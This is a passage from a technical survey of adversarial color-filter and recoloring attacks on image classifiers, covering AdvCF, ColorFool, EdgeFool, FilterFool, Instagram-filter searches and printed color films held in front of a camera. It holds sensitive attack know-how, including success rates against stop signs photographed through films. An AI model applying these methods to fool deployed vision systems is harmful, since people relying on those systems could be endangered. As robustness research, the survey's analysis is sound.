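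In the ImageNet tests, Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces, $\varepsilon = 16$, a step length of 1 and 100 iterations. At these settings a parameter can range only from 0.016 to 0.25, so a single step can carry it from one limit to the other. The attack probably jumps between strongly bent curves at first, but it still had a success rate of 88.7 percent on Inception v3 in both the first version of the paper and the later one. Using cross-entropy as the loss instead gave similar results.

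### How far can a color move?

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits ratios between parameters, so it is hard to compare with a bound on pixel values. Zhao and colleagues do not convert one into the other, but a little algebra on their formula gives the conversion.

Call the sum of all the parameters below a value $x$ by the name $A$ and the sum of those above it $B$, and divide the piece that contains $x$ between the two in proportion. Then $F(x) = A/(A+B)$. To push $x$ up as far as possible, the attacker sets every piece below it to the upper limit and every piece above it to the lower limit. That makes $A = \varepsilon x$ and $B = 1 - x$, so the highest value the filter can reach is

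$$F_{\max}(x) = \frac{\varepsilon x}{\varepsilon x + 1 - x}$$

The distance between $F_{\max}(x)$ and $x$ is greatest where $F_{\max}$ has a slope of 1, which happens at $x = 1/(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1)$. At that point the value rises to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1)$, and the shift is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon} - 1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

The reverse arrangement lowers a light value by the same amount. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the filter can raise a channel value from 0.2 to 0.8, a shift of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common L-infinity bound for noise, 8/255, allows a shift of 0.03, about a nineteenth as much.

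| ε | Largest possible shift (0 to 1) | In steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 122 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 153 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 198 |

The number of pieces hardly affects these figures, because it only determines where the curve may bend. Tying the limits to $1/K$ has the advantage that a given $\varepsilon$ permits almost the same overall shift with 8 pieces as with 64, which was not true of the penalty in ACE.

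When Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF on Inception v3 at $\varepsilon = 16$, the largest change in each picture averaged 90 steps, nearly 60 percent of the possible maximum. At $\varepsilon = 8$ and with 32 pieces, the average was 77 steps. Both averages are well above ACE's 46 steps. AdvCF also altered about 97 percent of the pixels, while ACE altered 43 percent. The bound made the attack easier to describe, but at the usual setting it also moved the pictures further from their originals.

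A noise attacker can choose every pixel value separately, while the filter has to change all equal values in a channel the same way. On the same pictures, a noise attack with a bound of only 2/255 succeeded more often than AdvCF did at $\varepsilon = 16$, so the filter is not a nineteen times stronger attack than noise.

### More pieces and looser bounds

Raising $\varepsilon$ increases both the success rate and the visible change in color. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, using more pieces also raises the success rate because the attack can treat similar shades differently, but optimization takes longer. Zhao and colleagues reached 80.0 percent success with 32 pieces and $\varepsilon = 8$, and 88.7 percent with 64 pieces and $\varepsilon = 16$. They also reported that reducing the number of pieces from 64 to 8 shortened the running time by a quarter and lowered the success rate by 15 percent. The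 full version took 12 seconds for one picture, or about one second per picture in batches of 25.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the parameter bound need not be tight, because the filter keeps colors uniform even when the changes are large. Pixels with exactly the same value in a channel do stay the same. Pixels with merely similar values may not. A piece is steepest when it alone sits at the upper limit and all the others are at the lower one, which gives it a slope of

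$$\frac{K\varepsilon}{K - 1 + \varepsilon}$$

With 8 pieces and $\varepsilon = 4$, the setting used for one of the example pictures in the AdvCF paper, the slope can reach 2.9. With 64 pieces and $\varepsilon = 16$, it can reach 13, so two values that differ by 2 steps out of 255 could end up 26 steps apart. In a clear evening sky, where the colors change gradually, a jump that large could produce a visible band. The bound limits how far colors move overall, but with many pieces it does little to prevent abrupt changes between neighboring shades.

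Using more pieces also weakens the claim that people can understand the edit. Anyone who has used an editing program can see from an 8-piece curve that it, for example, darkens the shadows and adds red to the mid-tones. A 64-piece curve has one piece for every four brightness levels in an ordinary image file and may zigzag in ways no photographer would draw. A person can still reproduce the edit by hand, but it no longer looks like normal retouching.

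Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, raised both settings in an attack on a model that scores the technical quality of photographs. The aim was to lower the score so that an automatic system would not pick someone's picture for advertising. With 64 pieces and $\varepsilon = 16$, the model still rated 48 percent of the attacked pictures as high quality. Doubling $\varepsilon$ to 32 reduced that to 33 percent. With 256 pieces, about one for every brightness level, the model rated 50 percent as high quality at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 22 percent at $\varepsilon = 64$.

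In these results, loosening the bound strengthened the attack, but going from 64 to 256 pieces at the same $\varepsilon$ did not. Zhao nevertheless concludes that both looser bounds and more pieces help. The attack ran for only 20 iterations, which may have been too few to make use of 256 pieces. Some of the resulting pictures had oversaturated colors.

In all these tests, the filter had the same number of evenly spaced pieces for every picture, which wastes much of the filter on some photographs. In a foggy landscape, all the red values might lie between 0.5 and 0.75. Only 16 of the 64 pieces would then separate one shade from another, and the other 48 could only stretch or shift that whole range. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the attack more freedom in the range where most of a picture's colors lie, but they did not build this.

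### Why random curves fail

Gradients work better than random trial for choosing a curve's settings, even though there are few of them. For ACE, Zhao and colleagues tested random search by drawing every parameter at random between 0 and 1 and trying one curve after another. The gradient version did better with far fewer iterations. Adding pieces to the curve improved the gradient version but made random search worse.

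Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison for AdvCF, using random parameters within the same limits. Even with ten times as many trials, random search succeeded much less often at the same $\varepsilon$. They attribute this to the number of possible curves growing exponentially with the number of pieces, which makes successful ones too rare to find by luck.

Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that random parameters average out. The height of the curve at any point depends on a sum of parameters, so high and low values offset each other. At $\varepsilon = 16$ and with 64 pieces, a random curve typically moves a mid-gray value by about 8 steps out of 255, although the bound would allow 112. With 8 pieces, the typical shift is about 23 steps. Nearly all random curves with many pieces therefore stay close to the diagonal and hardly change the picture. To bend the curve strongly,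 the attack has to raise a long run of neighboring parameters together. The attacker can use gradients to find that all the parameters in the run should move in the same direction.

This makes the comparison a little unfair to random search. An attacker without gradients could draw a few points at random and run a smooth curve through them, which would produce bolder edits from the same number of trials. The tests show that gradients beat independent random draws, but not how well a better-designed random search would do.

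### Aiming for an Instagram style

Neither the penalty nor the bound makes a picture attractive. They only keep it from straying too far. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a version that aims for a look people already like. They first apply an Instagram filter to the photograph, which gives a target image $x_{\text{enh}}$, and then solve

$$\min_\theta \; L_{CW}\big(F_\theta(x), l\big) + \lambda\, \big\|F_\theta(x) - x_{\text{enh}}\big\|_2^2$$

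where $L_{CW}$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss and $l$ the original label. The first term moves the classifier toward an error, and the second moves the colors toward those of the target.

The optimization starts from the original photograph, not from the target, so that one set of curves describes the whole edit. The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.0001, but it multiplies a squared distance summed over all 268,203 pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and differ from the target by 0.1 on average, the second term comes to at least 0.27, enough to matter next to a lead of 2 logits. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the weight for each picture because they wanted a general style, not a close match.

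One test used two popular Instagram styles, Nashville and Toaster. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1 percent on the original images to 8.7 percent with the optimized Nashville filter and 8.5 percent with the optimized Toaster filter. The ordinary Instagram filters lowered it only to 86.2 and 87.8 percent, so most of the errors came from the optimized curves rather than the style.

This variant loses part of AdvCF's advantage. Its objective has no $\varepsilon$ and again penalizes the distance to the target, so a defender cannot state in advance which edits the attacker may make. The curves also cannot copy every style exactly, because they change equal values the same way everywhere in the image. They cannot, for example, darken only the corners or add a glow in the middle of the frame.

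How well the style survives depends on how hard the model is to fool. Zhao also tried to give images the look of the Nashville filter while attacking the quality-scoring model, but the images did not take on that look. Zhao attributes this to the optimization having to concentrate on lowering the score. Including a style in the objective encourages that style but does not guarantee it, so the style can be lost when it conflicts with fooling the model.

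### Separate curves for separate objects

The ACE paper partly addresses the filter's inability to distinguish objects. A segmentation network, which outlines the things in a picture, first divides the photograph into regions. Each region then gets its own curve and its own weight in the penalty. For a picture of a cat on a blanket, Zhao and colleagues found that a strict penalty for the cat and a loose one for the blanket looked more realistic than the reverse, because blankets come in more colors than cats do.

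Unlike the true-color hints in cAdv, the penalty on the cat's curve applies throughout the attack. But the attack needs a second neural network to draw the outlines, and that network can make mistakes. If it puts part of the cat's tail in the blanket's region, that part changes color with the blanket.

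## Which other recoloring and filter attacks have been built?

ACE can optionally give each object its own tone curve. Other attacks begin by outlining the regions of a photograph and deciding how each may change, then look for colors that fool the classifier. Others keep the idea of a photo filter but replace the tone curve with a small neural network or a set of ready-made Instagram filters. Several of these attacks need no gradients, so they also work on a classifier that returns only a label.

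### Random colors within natural ranges

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) designed *ColorFool* to avoid the unnatural colors of Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts. The attack first runs a segmentation network that recognizes 150 kinds of region. It treats people, sky, vegetation and water as sensitive categories because viewers would notice odd colors there.

ColorFool works in CIELAB and leaves the lightness channel unchanged, as cAdv does. Within a region, it adds one random shift to the a channel of every pixel and another to the b channel. The range of allowed shifts depends on the kind of region.

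| Region | Where a full shift may put its colors |
|---|---|
| People | No change at all |
| Vegetation | Between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | Anywhere |

Suppose the a values of a lawn run from −40 to −10, where negative numbers are green and positive ones are red. The allowed shift runs from −88, which takes the greenest pixel to the end of the scale at −128, to +10, which takes the least green pixel to a neutral 0. The lawn can therefore become greener or duller but never red. For everything outside the four categories, the shift can be almost any number on the scale. As the formula is written, the same shift applies to all these regions, including a wall, a car and a sofa in the same image.

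ColorFool searches by trial and error. On trial $n$ of at most $N$, it multiplies its random color shifts by $n/N$, so the first attempts barely change the picture and later ones change it more. It stops at the first image that changes the classifier's answer, so the images are more garish when the classifier is harder to fool.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed the predictions of three classifiers in 91.7 to 99.5 percent of cases. These rates include images that the classifier had already mislabeled. To test how much the attack depends on chance, Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of thirteen photographs. When every run on an image succeeded, the attack usually needed few trials, and most runs on the same image produced the same wrong label.

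Simple image cleaning rarely exposes recoloring attacks because they leave no fine-grained noise to remove. In one test on photographs of private places, a detector compared the classifier's output before and after JPEG compression, smoothing and color-depth reduction. It flagged 25 percent of ColorFool's images, compared with 81 to 99 percent for four noise attacks.

It is less clear how much the protected regions achieve. Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ColorFool with a version that has no color limits for any region. On ImageNet, the limits lowered the attack's success rate by at most about three percentage points. The evidence that they improve the pictures comes mainly from examples. The paper's automatic quality score, from a model that predicts how people would rate a photograph, is practically the same with and without the limits (about 5.24 for each on ImageNet, and 5.23 for the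 originals). This score doesn't react to unnatural colors such as a green face, so it is a poor measure of whether colors look natural.

ColorFool's limits also assume that vegetation is green and the sky is blue. A red maple in autumn has positive a values throughout, so every shift that ColorFool allows moves it toward green. An orange sunset likewise can only move toward blue. ColorFool doesn't limit the colors of animals or food, so a dog or a banana can turn any color.

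Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *ALA* that the result also depends on the segmentation. If the network splits a sea into two parts, the parts may come out in different colors.

### Borrowing colors from other photographs

*Natural Color Fool* criticizes ColorFool for relying on its authors' intuition about which regions matter and for adding uncontrolled colors everywhere else. The attack it proposes takes its colors from real photographs in ADE20K, a collection with labeled outlines around the objects. ColorFool's segmentation network was trained on the same collection. The new attack uses a library of 20 typical color distributions for each of 150 kinds of object. One distribution for cars might be mostly red with some black, and another mostly silver.

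The attack also needs a substitute classifier whose gradients it can use:

1. A segmentation network labels the regions of the photograph.
2. For every kind of object in it, the attack draws a color distribution at random from the library. It merges these into one target for the whole picture, in which each object counts in proportion to its area.
3. It recolors the photograph to match the target, using the formula below.
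4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 50 random targets and keeps the one that brings the substitute closest to an error, or furthest into one.
5. It improves this recoloring with 15 gradient steps.
6. It starts again from step 2, ten times in all, and keeps the best result.

The recoloring in step 3 treats the pixels as a cloud of points in CIELAB space, and moves and stretches the cloud:

$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H$$

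Here $\mu_x$ is the average color of the photograph, $\mu_H$ is the average color of the target, and $T$ is a 3-by-3 matrix that gives the photograph's colors the same spread as the target's. With a single channel, $T$ would be the target's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. For example, if the b values of a photograph average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and those of the target average −20 with a standard deviation of 10, then $T = 2$. A pixel with a b value of 15 then gets a new b value of 2 × (15 − 10) − 20 = −10, which turns it from slightly yellow to slightly blue.

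With three channels, many matrices produce the right spread. The attack uses the one that moves the colors least overall, a known solution from the mathematics of transport problems:

$$T = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_x^{1/2}\,\Sigma_H\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_H$ are the covariance matrices, which describe the spread of the colors in the photograph and in the target. The gradient steps may then change each of the nine entries of $T$ by at most 0.2.

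The formula applies the same matrix and the same averages to every pixel, so it does not quite give each object a realistic color distribution, as the paper describes. Twelve numbers describe the whole edit, and pixels that start with the same color end with the same color, as under a tone curve. The segmentation affects only the attack's target, and a small object has little effect on that target. A red bird that fills 2 percent of a picture contributes 2 percent of the target, and its color after the edit depends mostly on which colors suit the sky.

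The attack's main strength is transfer, meaning that its images also fool models they weren't made against. Images made against ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 72.1 percent of the time, although VGG-19 already mislabeled 11.4 percent of the originals. Much of this transfer comes from the library. Without it, the attack could make only small adjustments to the original colors, and images made against Inception v3 fooled ResNet-18 24.6 percent of the time, down from 57.7 percent. Most of the library's benefit came from the first 30 kinds of object. Against Inception v3 itself, the full attack succeeded on 83.8 percent of images, compared with 51.6 percent without the gradient steps and restarts.

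The paper's one stated limitation is that 20 distributions per object cannot cover all the colors an object may have. The attack also has no setting like AdvCF's $\varepsilon$, because its bound of 0.2 applies only to the final adjustment. The earlier change to the library's colors can be of any size.

### A network that sharpens the picture

Photographers also make pictures look crisper by strengthening fine detail. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) turned this edit into an attack. It changes only the lightness channel and leaves the color channels, a and b, unchanged, which is the reverse of what cAdv and ColorFool do. It is therefore a borderline case for this report, since it alters tone and texture but not hue.

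EdgeFool splits a photograph into a smooth version and the detail that smoothing removes, such as fur, bark or brickwork. A small convolutional network, with around 30,000 weights judging by its layer sizes, produces the smooth version. The attack then amplifies the detail and adds it back. The published formula multiplies weak detail by about 3.75, and its output levels off at 50 points on the 100-point lightness scale for strong detail.

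The attacker trains this network on the photograph under attack. The training loss combines the Carlini-Wagner loss with the squared distance between the network's smooth version and the output of a standard smoothing filter. Training stops when the sharpened picture fools the classifier and the smooth version is close enough to the filter's output. The attack works through the small difference that remains, because the sharpening step enlarges whatever the network leaves out of the smooth version.

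Shamsabadi and colleagues report that EdgeFool images made against ResNet-50 fooled it more than 99 percent of the time and fooled AlexNet 52 percent of the time. Since the attack adds fine detail, smoothing can partly undo it. A detector that compared each ImageNet picture with a lightly smoothed copy flagged 32 percent of EdgeFool's images on ResNet-50 and 14 percent of those made with random hue shifts.

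### A network that imitates a filter

The same three researchers then generalized the method. In FilterFool, which Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, describe, the attacker picks an ordinary filter and trains a small network to imitate it while misleading the classifier. They tried four filters:

- Linear and nonlinear detail enhancement both sharpen the picture, roughly as EdgeFool does.
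- Gamma correction raises each pixel value to the power $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the power is 2, so a mid-gray of 0.5 darkens to 0.25.
- The log transformation spreads out the dark values and compresses the bright ones, which brings out detail in shadows.

The network outputs a change to add to the photograph. Part of the loss compares this change with the one the real filter would make, both pixel by pixel and with SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Training ends when the two changes are close enough and the classifier is wrong, or after 3,000 iterations.

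The other part of the loss deals with a weakness of untargeted attacks. ImageNet has labels for 130 breeds of dog, so an attack can "succeed" by turning a Labrador into a golden retriever. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested six earlier attacks on 390 dog pictures and found that between 317 and 352 of the attacked images simply became another breed. They therefore sorted the thousand labels into eleven groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothes, and defined a loss that is satisfied only by an error outside the group:

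$$L = \sum_{i \in s} \max(z_i, 0) \;-\; \max_{i \notin s} z_i$$

Here $s$ is the group of the original label and $z_i$ are the logits of the attacked image. Suppose the logits are 8 for Labrador, 7 for golden retriever, 3 for beagle, 5 for sofa, and negative for everything else. The Carlini-Wagner loss is 8 − 7 = 1, and the easiest way to bring it below zero is to swap the top two breeds. FilterFool's loss is 8 + 7 + 3 − 5 = 13, which falls below zero only when the sofa logit exceeds all the dog logits combined.

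Some success rates are lower by this stricter standard. In the same paper's count, ColorFool changed ResNet50's label on 91.7 percent of images but moved only 40.0 percent into a different group. FilterFool moved 99.9 to 100 percent into a different group, whichever filter it imitated.

An ordinary log transformation fooled ResNet50 on 6 percent of images, while FilterFool's imitation of it fooled ResNet50 on all of them, although the SSIM between the two outputs was 0.99. In a viewing test, people saw no difference between such pairs about 83 percent of the time. Nearly all of the errors therefore come from the small deviations that FilterFool's network adds to the filter's effect, and these resemble a noise attack more than a recoloring.

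Other results in the paper fit this reading. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the log version's success on ResNet50 from 100 to 33 percent, while ColorFool's dropped from 92 to 61 percent. The log version transferred to AlexNet in 17.5 percent of cases, compared with 59.2 percent for ColorFool. The version that imitates nonlinear detail enhancement, a stronger edit, transferred in 52.3 percent. With a stronger filter, more of the attack's effect comes from the visible edit and carries over to other classifiers.

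### A tone curve for lightness alone

Huang and colleagues built ALA, which uses the same piecewise formula as AdvCF but applies it only to the lightness channel of CIELAB. They argue that recoloring can produce a purple river or a green sky, as ACE sometimes does, whereas people are used to seeing the same scene in different light.

With a single rising curve, the attack's success rate was about 10 percent below that of other white-box unrestricted attacks. Huang and colleagues blamed the rule that a lighter pixel must stay lighter. They dropped the rule by allowing negative parameters, and started the search from random curves instead of the diagonal. The success rate rose, but many images came out overexposed or had large areas of nearly uniform brightness. To counter these faults, they kept the output between the darkest and lightest values of the original photograph. They also added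 a term to the objective that pushes the parameters away from zero, because parameters near zero flatten parts of the curve and merge different shades into one.

Where the curve falls, light and dark swap as in a photographic negative, and shadows on a face can end up brighter than the skin around them. They defend this by arguing that real lighting is complicated and that an extra lamp can easily make a dark object brighter than its surroundings. But a lamp brightens one place, while the curve changes every pixel of a given lightness anywhere in the image.

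### Instagram filters in the right order

Every attack so far calculates a new edit for each photograph. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, looked for one edit that works on most photographs. They programmed imitations of five popular Instagram filters:

- Clarendon brightens light areas, darkens dark ones and cools both, while keeping the mid-tones warm.
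- Juno intensifies reds and yellows.
- Reyes brightens the picture and fades its colors for an old-time look.
- Gingham lowers highlights and saturation and adds a soft white glow.
- Lark raises the exposure, strengthens blues and greens and weakens reds.

Each filter has two settings. The intensity $\alpha$ controls the effect itself, for example how much red and yellow Juno adds. The strength $s$ blends the filtered picture $x^*$ with the unfiltered one:

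$$(1 - s)\,x + s\,x^*$$

The filter has no effect at $s = 0$ and its full effect at $s = 1$. Baia and colleagues first inspected sample images, then restricted both settings to ranges in which the images still looked acceptable.

They use an evolutionary search with two nested loops. The outer loop holds ten candidate sequences of filters. It creates new sequences by joining the beginning of one to the end of another, and sometimes swaps in a different filter. The inner loop tunes the settings of each new sequence. After each round, the search keeps the ten candidates that do best at changing the classifier's answers and evading Feature Squeezing, a detector of the same kind as the one in the ColorFool test.

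Baia and colleagues searched for a filter sequence using 200 small CIFAR-10 photographs, then applied the best one unchanged to 9,800 others. It changed the classifier's answer on about 64 percent of them, and the detector caught about 3.5 percent of those successful attacks. Their settings imply that the search takes roughly 100,000 classifications, or about ten for each of the 9,800 images. After the search, the attacker needs no further access to the classifier and can apply the filters from a phone.

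Using all five filters worked best. In one version of the search, it succeeded on 70 percent of the 200 training images, compared with 46.5 percent for three filters and 43.5 percent for four. Since no filter may appear twice, five filters can be ordered in only 120 ways, few enough to try them all, so most of the search effort goes into the ten settings. Four filters should do about as well as three or better, because an attacker could add a fourth at very low strength to the best three. The search probably stopped before it found the best sequences.

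The published tests targeted a single small network with no defense built into its training. The photographs were 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which hardly anyone could tell a tasteful filter from a crude one. Baia and colleagues also don't report how often the same five filters cause errors at ordinary settings, so it is hard to say how much the evolutionary search contributes.

### Imitating a photo editor at work

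Two further attacks combine several kinds of edit. One is *GLoFool*, by Agarla and Cavallaro. Each attempt first adjusts contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance (which mainly boosts weak colors) and a sepia tint, in random order and at random strengths. It then divides the picture into regions with a segmentation algorithm and shifts each region's color by a random amount in a random direction on the a-b plane. The maximum shift grows with each attempt, up to 1,500 attempts. Like ColorFool, GLoFool needs only the classifier's label.

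GLoFool has a cautious version that limits color shifts to 64 units, and a bold one that allows 128 and applies stronger filters. The bold version also uses the third adversarial image it finds rather than the first. On ResNet-18, the two succeeded on 93.6 and 99.6 percent of images. On ConvNeXt-L, a newer and more accurate network, they succeeded on 64.2 and 90.6 percent, and the bold version's images were the least similar to their originals of any attack in that comparison. GLoFool does not use ColorFool's list of sensitive regions, so a face can change color as much as a wall, and it relies instead on trying small changes before large ones.

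Agarla and Cavallaro describe RetouchUAA as an attack built on a module that imitates the way people edit photographs. The attacker optimizes this module using gradients from the classifier, while a second network, a U-Net (a common design for turning one image into another), keeps the result close to a human retouching style. This resembles AdvCF's Instagram variant, except that a network supplies the guidance, so the style depends on what that network has learned.

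The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones. "Helper network" means a trained network other than the classifier under attack or its substitute. The last column gives a judgment, based on each method's formulas, of whether someone could copy a finished edit, not whether they could have found it.

| Attack | What the attacker searches over | Gradients? | Helper network | Could a person repeat the edit in ordinary software? |
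|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Color hints and their mask | Yes | Colorization | No |
| ACE, AdvCF | Tone curves | Yes | None in the basic versions | Yes, but 64 pieces are tedious |
| ColorFool | Color shifts for regions | No | Segmentation | Yes, with a mask for each region |
| Natural Color Fool | Library colors, then a 3-by-3 matrix | Yes | Segmentation | Yes, if someone converts the matrix to a color lookup table |
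| EdgeFool | Weights of a sharpening network | Yes | None; trains its own | No, only the general look |
| FilterFool | Weights of a filter-imitating network | Yes | None; trains its own | No, only the general look |
| ALA | A lightness curve | Yes | None | Yes, in a program with CIELAB curves |
| Instagram sequences | Order, intensity and strength of five filters | No | None | Yes, with the same filters |
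| GLoFool | Six adjustments and a color shift per region | No | Segmentation | Yes, with many masks |
| RetouchUAA | Settings of a retouching module | Yes | Style guidance | Probably, if its steps match the program's controls |

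## Can a colored film in front of the camera fool a classifier?

All the attacks described so far edit a finished image file, so the attacker needs access to the file before the classifier processes it. A colored film in front of the lens instead tints the picture as the camera takes it. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) choose the film's color and strength on a computer, print the film and photograph objects through it, without changing the objects or the image files. Their method and the tone-curve filter of Zhao and colleagues are both abbreviated AdvCF, but the two attacks are unrelated.

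### Blending a film into a picture

A film has two settings. Its color $c$ consists of a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and its intensity $I$ runs from 0 for a clear film to 1 for an opaque one. Hu and Shi call the tinted picture the output of a function that "simply synthesizes" image and film, and give no formula for it. The usual formula for a translucent overlay is a weighted average called alpha blending. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, use it to model colored dots on a lens. For a film of even strength it becomes

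$$x' = (1 - I)\,x + I\,c$$

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Hu co-wrote, describes its blending as a "simple linear fusion", so the film simulation very probably works this way too.

Take a green leaf with the RGB values (40, 120, 40) and a magenta film, (255, 0, 255), at an intensity of 0.4:

- Red becomes 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 255 = 126.
- Green becomes 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 0 = 72.
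- Blue becomes 126, like red.

The film turns the leaf a dull purple. It also turns white into pink (255, 153, 255) and black into dark purple (102, 0, 102), whereas a tone curve leaves both unchanged. The film reduces the difference between any two pixels to 60 percent of its original size, so the picture loses contrast, as it would in haze.

A real filter works differently, because it absorbs light and cannot add red to a black object. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), which describes an attack with colored lighting, models a filter by multiplying each channel by a number between 0 and 1. A magenta filter that passes all the red and blue but only 60 percent of the green would turn the leaf into (40, 72, 40), which is darker but still green. The purple haze in the blended version appears only if the film scatters stray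 light into the lens, as printed films may well do. Hu and Shi compare their images to photographs taken on hazy days, and report that the simulated and printed films looked much alike. But with a clear optical filter, the simulation would probably overstate the damage.

### Searching for a harmful film

The attacker needs only the classifier's label and its confidence in the correct label, not its gradients. Hu and Shi use a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one Baia and colleagues ran on Instagram filters. Each candidate film is a string of 26 bits, eight for each of the three color values and two for the intensity, so there are about 67 million possible films. The intensity can take four values, such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

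In each round, the algorithm blends every candidate film into the photograph and runs the result through the classifier. The search ends as soon as a film produces a wrong label, so it doesn't look for the faintest film that would work. If no film succeeds, the algorithm replaces the 10% of candidates that leave the classifier most confident in the correct label with new random ones. It then exchanges bits between candidates and flips some at random. A run with 100 candidates and 100 rounds needs at most 10,000 classifications.

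Hu and Shi tested the simulated films on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had labeled correctly, and 82.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. With a blue film, the classifier labeled a mud turtle a jellyfish. Hu and Shi attribute this error to the many training pictures of jellyfish against blue backgrounds. Some errors were smaller, such as labeling a cliff an alp.

Success depended heavily on the intensity:

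| Intensity | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.8 |
| 0.2 | 27.6 |
| 0.3 | 38.9 |
| 0.4 | 54.6 |
| 0.5 | 69.2 |
| 0.6 | 82.1 |
| 0.7 | 92.4 |

The main result of 82.1 percent matches the result at a film strength of 0.6, so it was probably measured with films of that strength. At that strength, the film contributes more to each pixel than the scene does, and only 40 percent of the original contrast remains. A fainter film, at 0.2, fooled the classifier on just over a quarter of the images.

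### The same 27 films on every picture

An attacker who sticks a film on a camera cannot change it for each new scene. Hu and Shi's second test is closer to this situation because it applies the same 27 films to every photograph. They took 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and blended each one with every film at an intensity of 0.4. The film colors are all the combinations of 0, 127 and 255 for red, green and blue. The resulting set of 1.35 million pictures, ImageNet-ColorFilm, measures the damage done by films that were not chosen for individual pictures.

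Magenta was the most harmful, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy by 36.56 points to 49.27 percent. That is a net loss of about 43 percent of the images the network had labeled correctly, compared with a 54.6 percent success rate at the same intensity in the first test. The two tests used different images, but the comparison suggests that a single well-chosen film causes most of the errors that a separate search for each picture would cause.

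*Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) gives results for six networks on what appears to be the same set under another name. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the networks.

| Film at intensity 0.4 | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Black | 82.7 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Gray | 81.9 | 74.9 | 60.6 |
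| White | 79.4 | 73.9 | 52.4 |
| Blue | 65.0 | 65.4 | 22.5 |
| Yellow | 63.8 | 68.1 | 23.4 |
| Cyan | 63.4 | 64.0 | 18.5 |
| Red | 62.8 | 67.0 | 24.6 |
| Green | 51.7 | 66.4 | 11.6 |
| Magenta | 49.3 | 67.3 | 12.1 |

The black, gray and white films reduce contrast exactly as much as the colored ones, but they lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, so the tint must cause most of the damage. The loss also varies greatly between networks. GoogLeNet lost at most 12 points, under the cyan film, while AlexNet lost 60 under the green one.

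Hu and Shi suspect that green does so much harm because the training set contains too many green pictures. That doesn't explain why magenta, its opposite, is just as harmful. Another possibility is that ordinary photographs vary a good deal between warm and cool light but seldom have a green or magenta cast, so the networks were trained on fewer examples of those casts.

The ranking of the colors is uncertain. A second table in the same paper, which compares ResNets of different depths, gives ResNet-50 the same accuracy on the original images but only 45.3 percent under magenta and 43.0 percent under yellow, which makes yellow the worst color. Hu and Shi don't explain the difference. They conclude from this table that deeper networks are no more robust, but its figures suggest that they are. Under yellow, ResNet-18 kept 46 percent of its original accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 64 percent.

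As a defense, they also propose training ResNet-50 on the tinted pictures. The retrained network labeled more than 99 percent of the film images correctly. The original network managed only 85.8 percent without film, so the test images were probably among those used for retraining. If so, the result is weak evidence that the defense would work on new photographs.

### Photographs through real films

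For the physical tests, Hu and Shi printed the films and held them in front of an iPhone 6s. Printing changes the colors, so they adjusted each film's color and intensity to compensate. They stacked several films when they needed a stronger tint.

Indoors, they photographed objects such as a cleaver, a plastic bag and a street sign, and 21 of the 26 pictures (80.8 percent) fooled ResNet-50. Outdoors, they photographed a black swan, a trash can and a street sign, and 86.7 percent of the 105 pictures fooled it. In a separate outdoor test on a stop sign, the success rate was 85.2 percent from straight ahead and from 45 degrees, and 77.8 percent from 30 degrees. They say the attack works by day and by night, but don't give separate rates.

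These tests are small. For the 26 indoor pictures, a standard 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 62 to 91 percent, and that assumes the pictures are independent, which several pictures of one object are not. A larger problem is that Hu and Shi don't report how often the classifier recognized the same objects from the same positions without a film.

The missing comparison matters for the claims about attack transfer. On seven other networks, the success rate of the successful digital images ranged from 26 percent on Inception v3 to 96 percent on AlexNet. With physical photographs, it was between 80 and 100 percent on all seven, and GoogLeNet went from 29 percent to 100 percent. The real films may have been more harmful than the simulated ones, but the networks may also have misclassified the photographed objects without any film.

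In *Impact of Color Variation*, Hu and Shi also photographed a street sign and a trash can through tinted filters. ResNet-50 misclassified the sign as a scoreboard or a coral reef, among other things, but they report no success rates.

### Dots and strips on the lens

Other physical tests colored only part of the lens. Before the film was developed, Li and colleagues used stickers with dots that appear in the picture as faint, blurry spots. To deal with printing errors, they printed 50 colors, photographed them and calculated how each printed color would look to the camera. They then optimized only over dots they knew they could make. On video of real objects, their stickers produced the chosen wrong label 52 percent of the time, averaged over five pairs of classes. Producing a chosen label is harder than causing any error, and each sticker had to work for a whole class of objects from many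 viewpoints.

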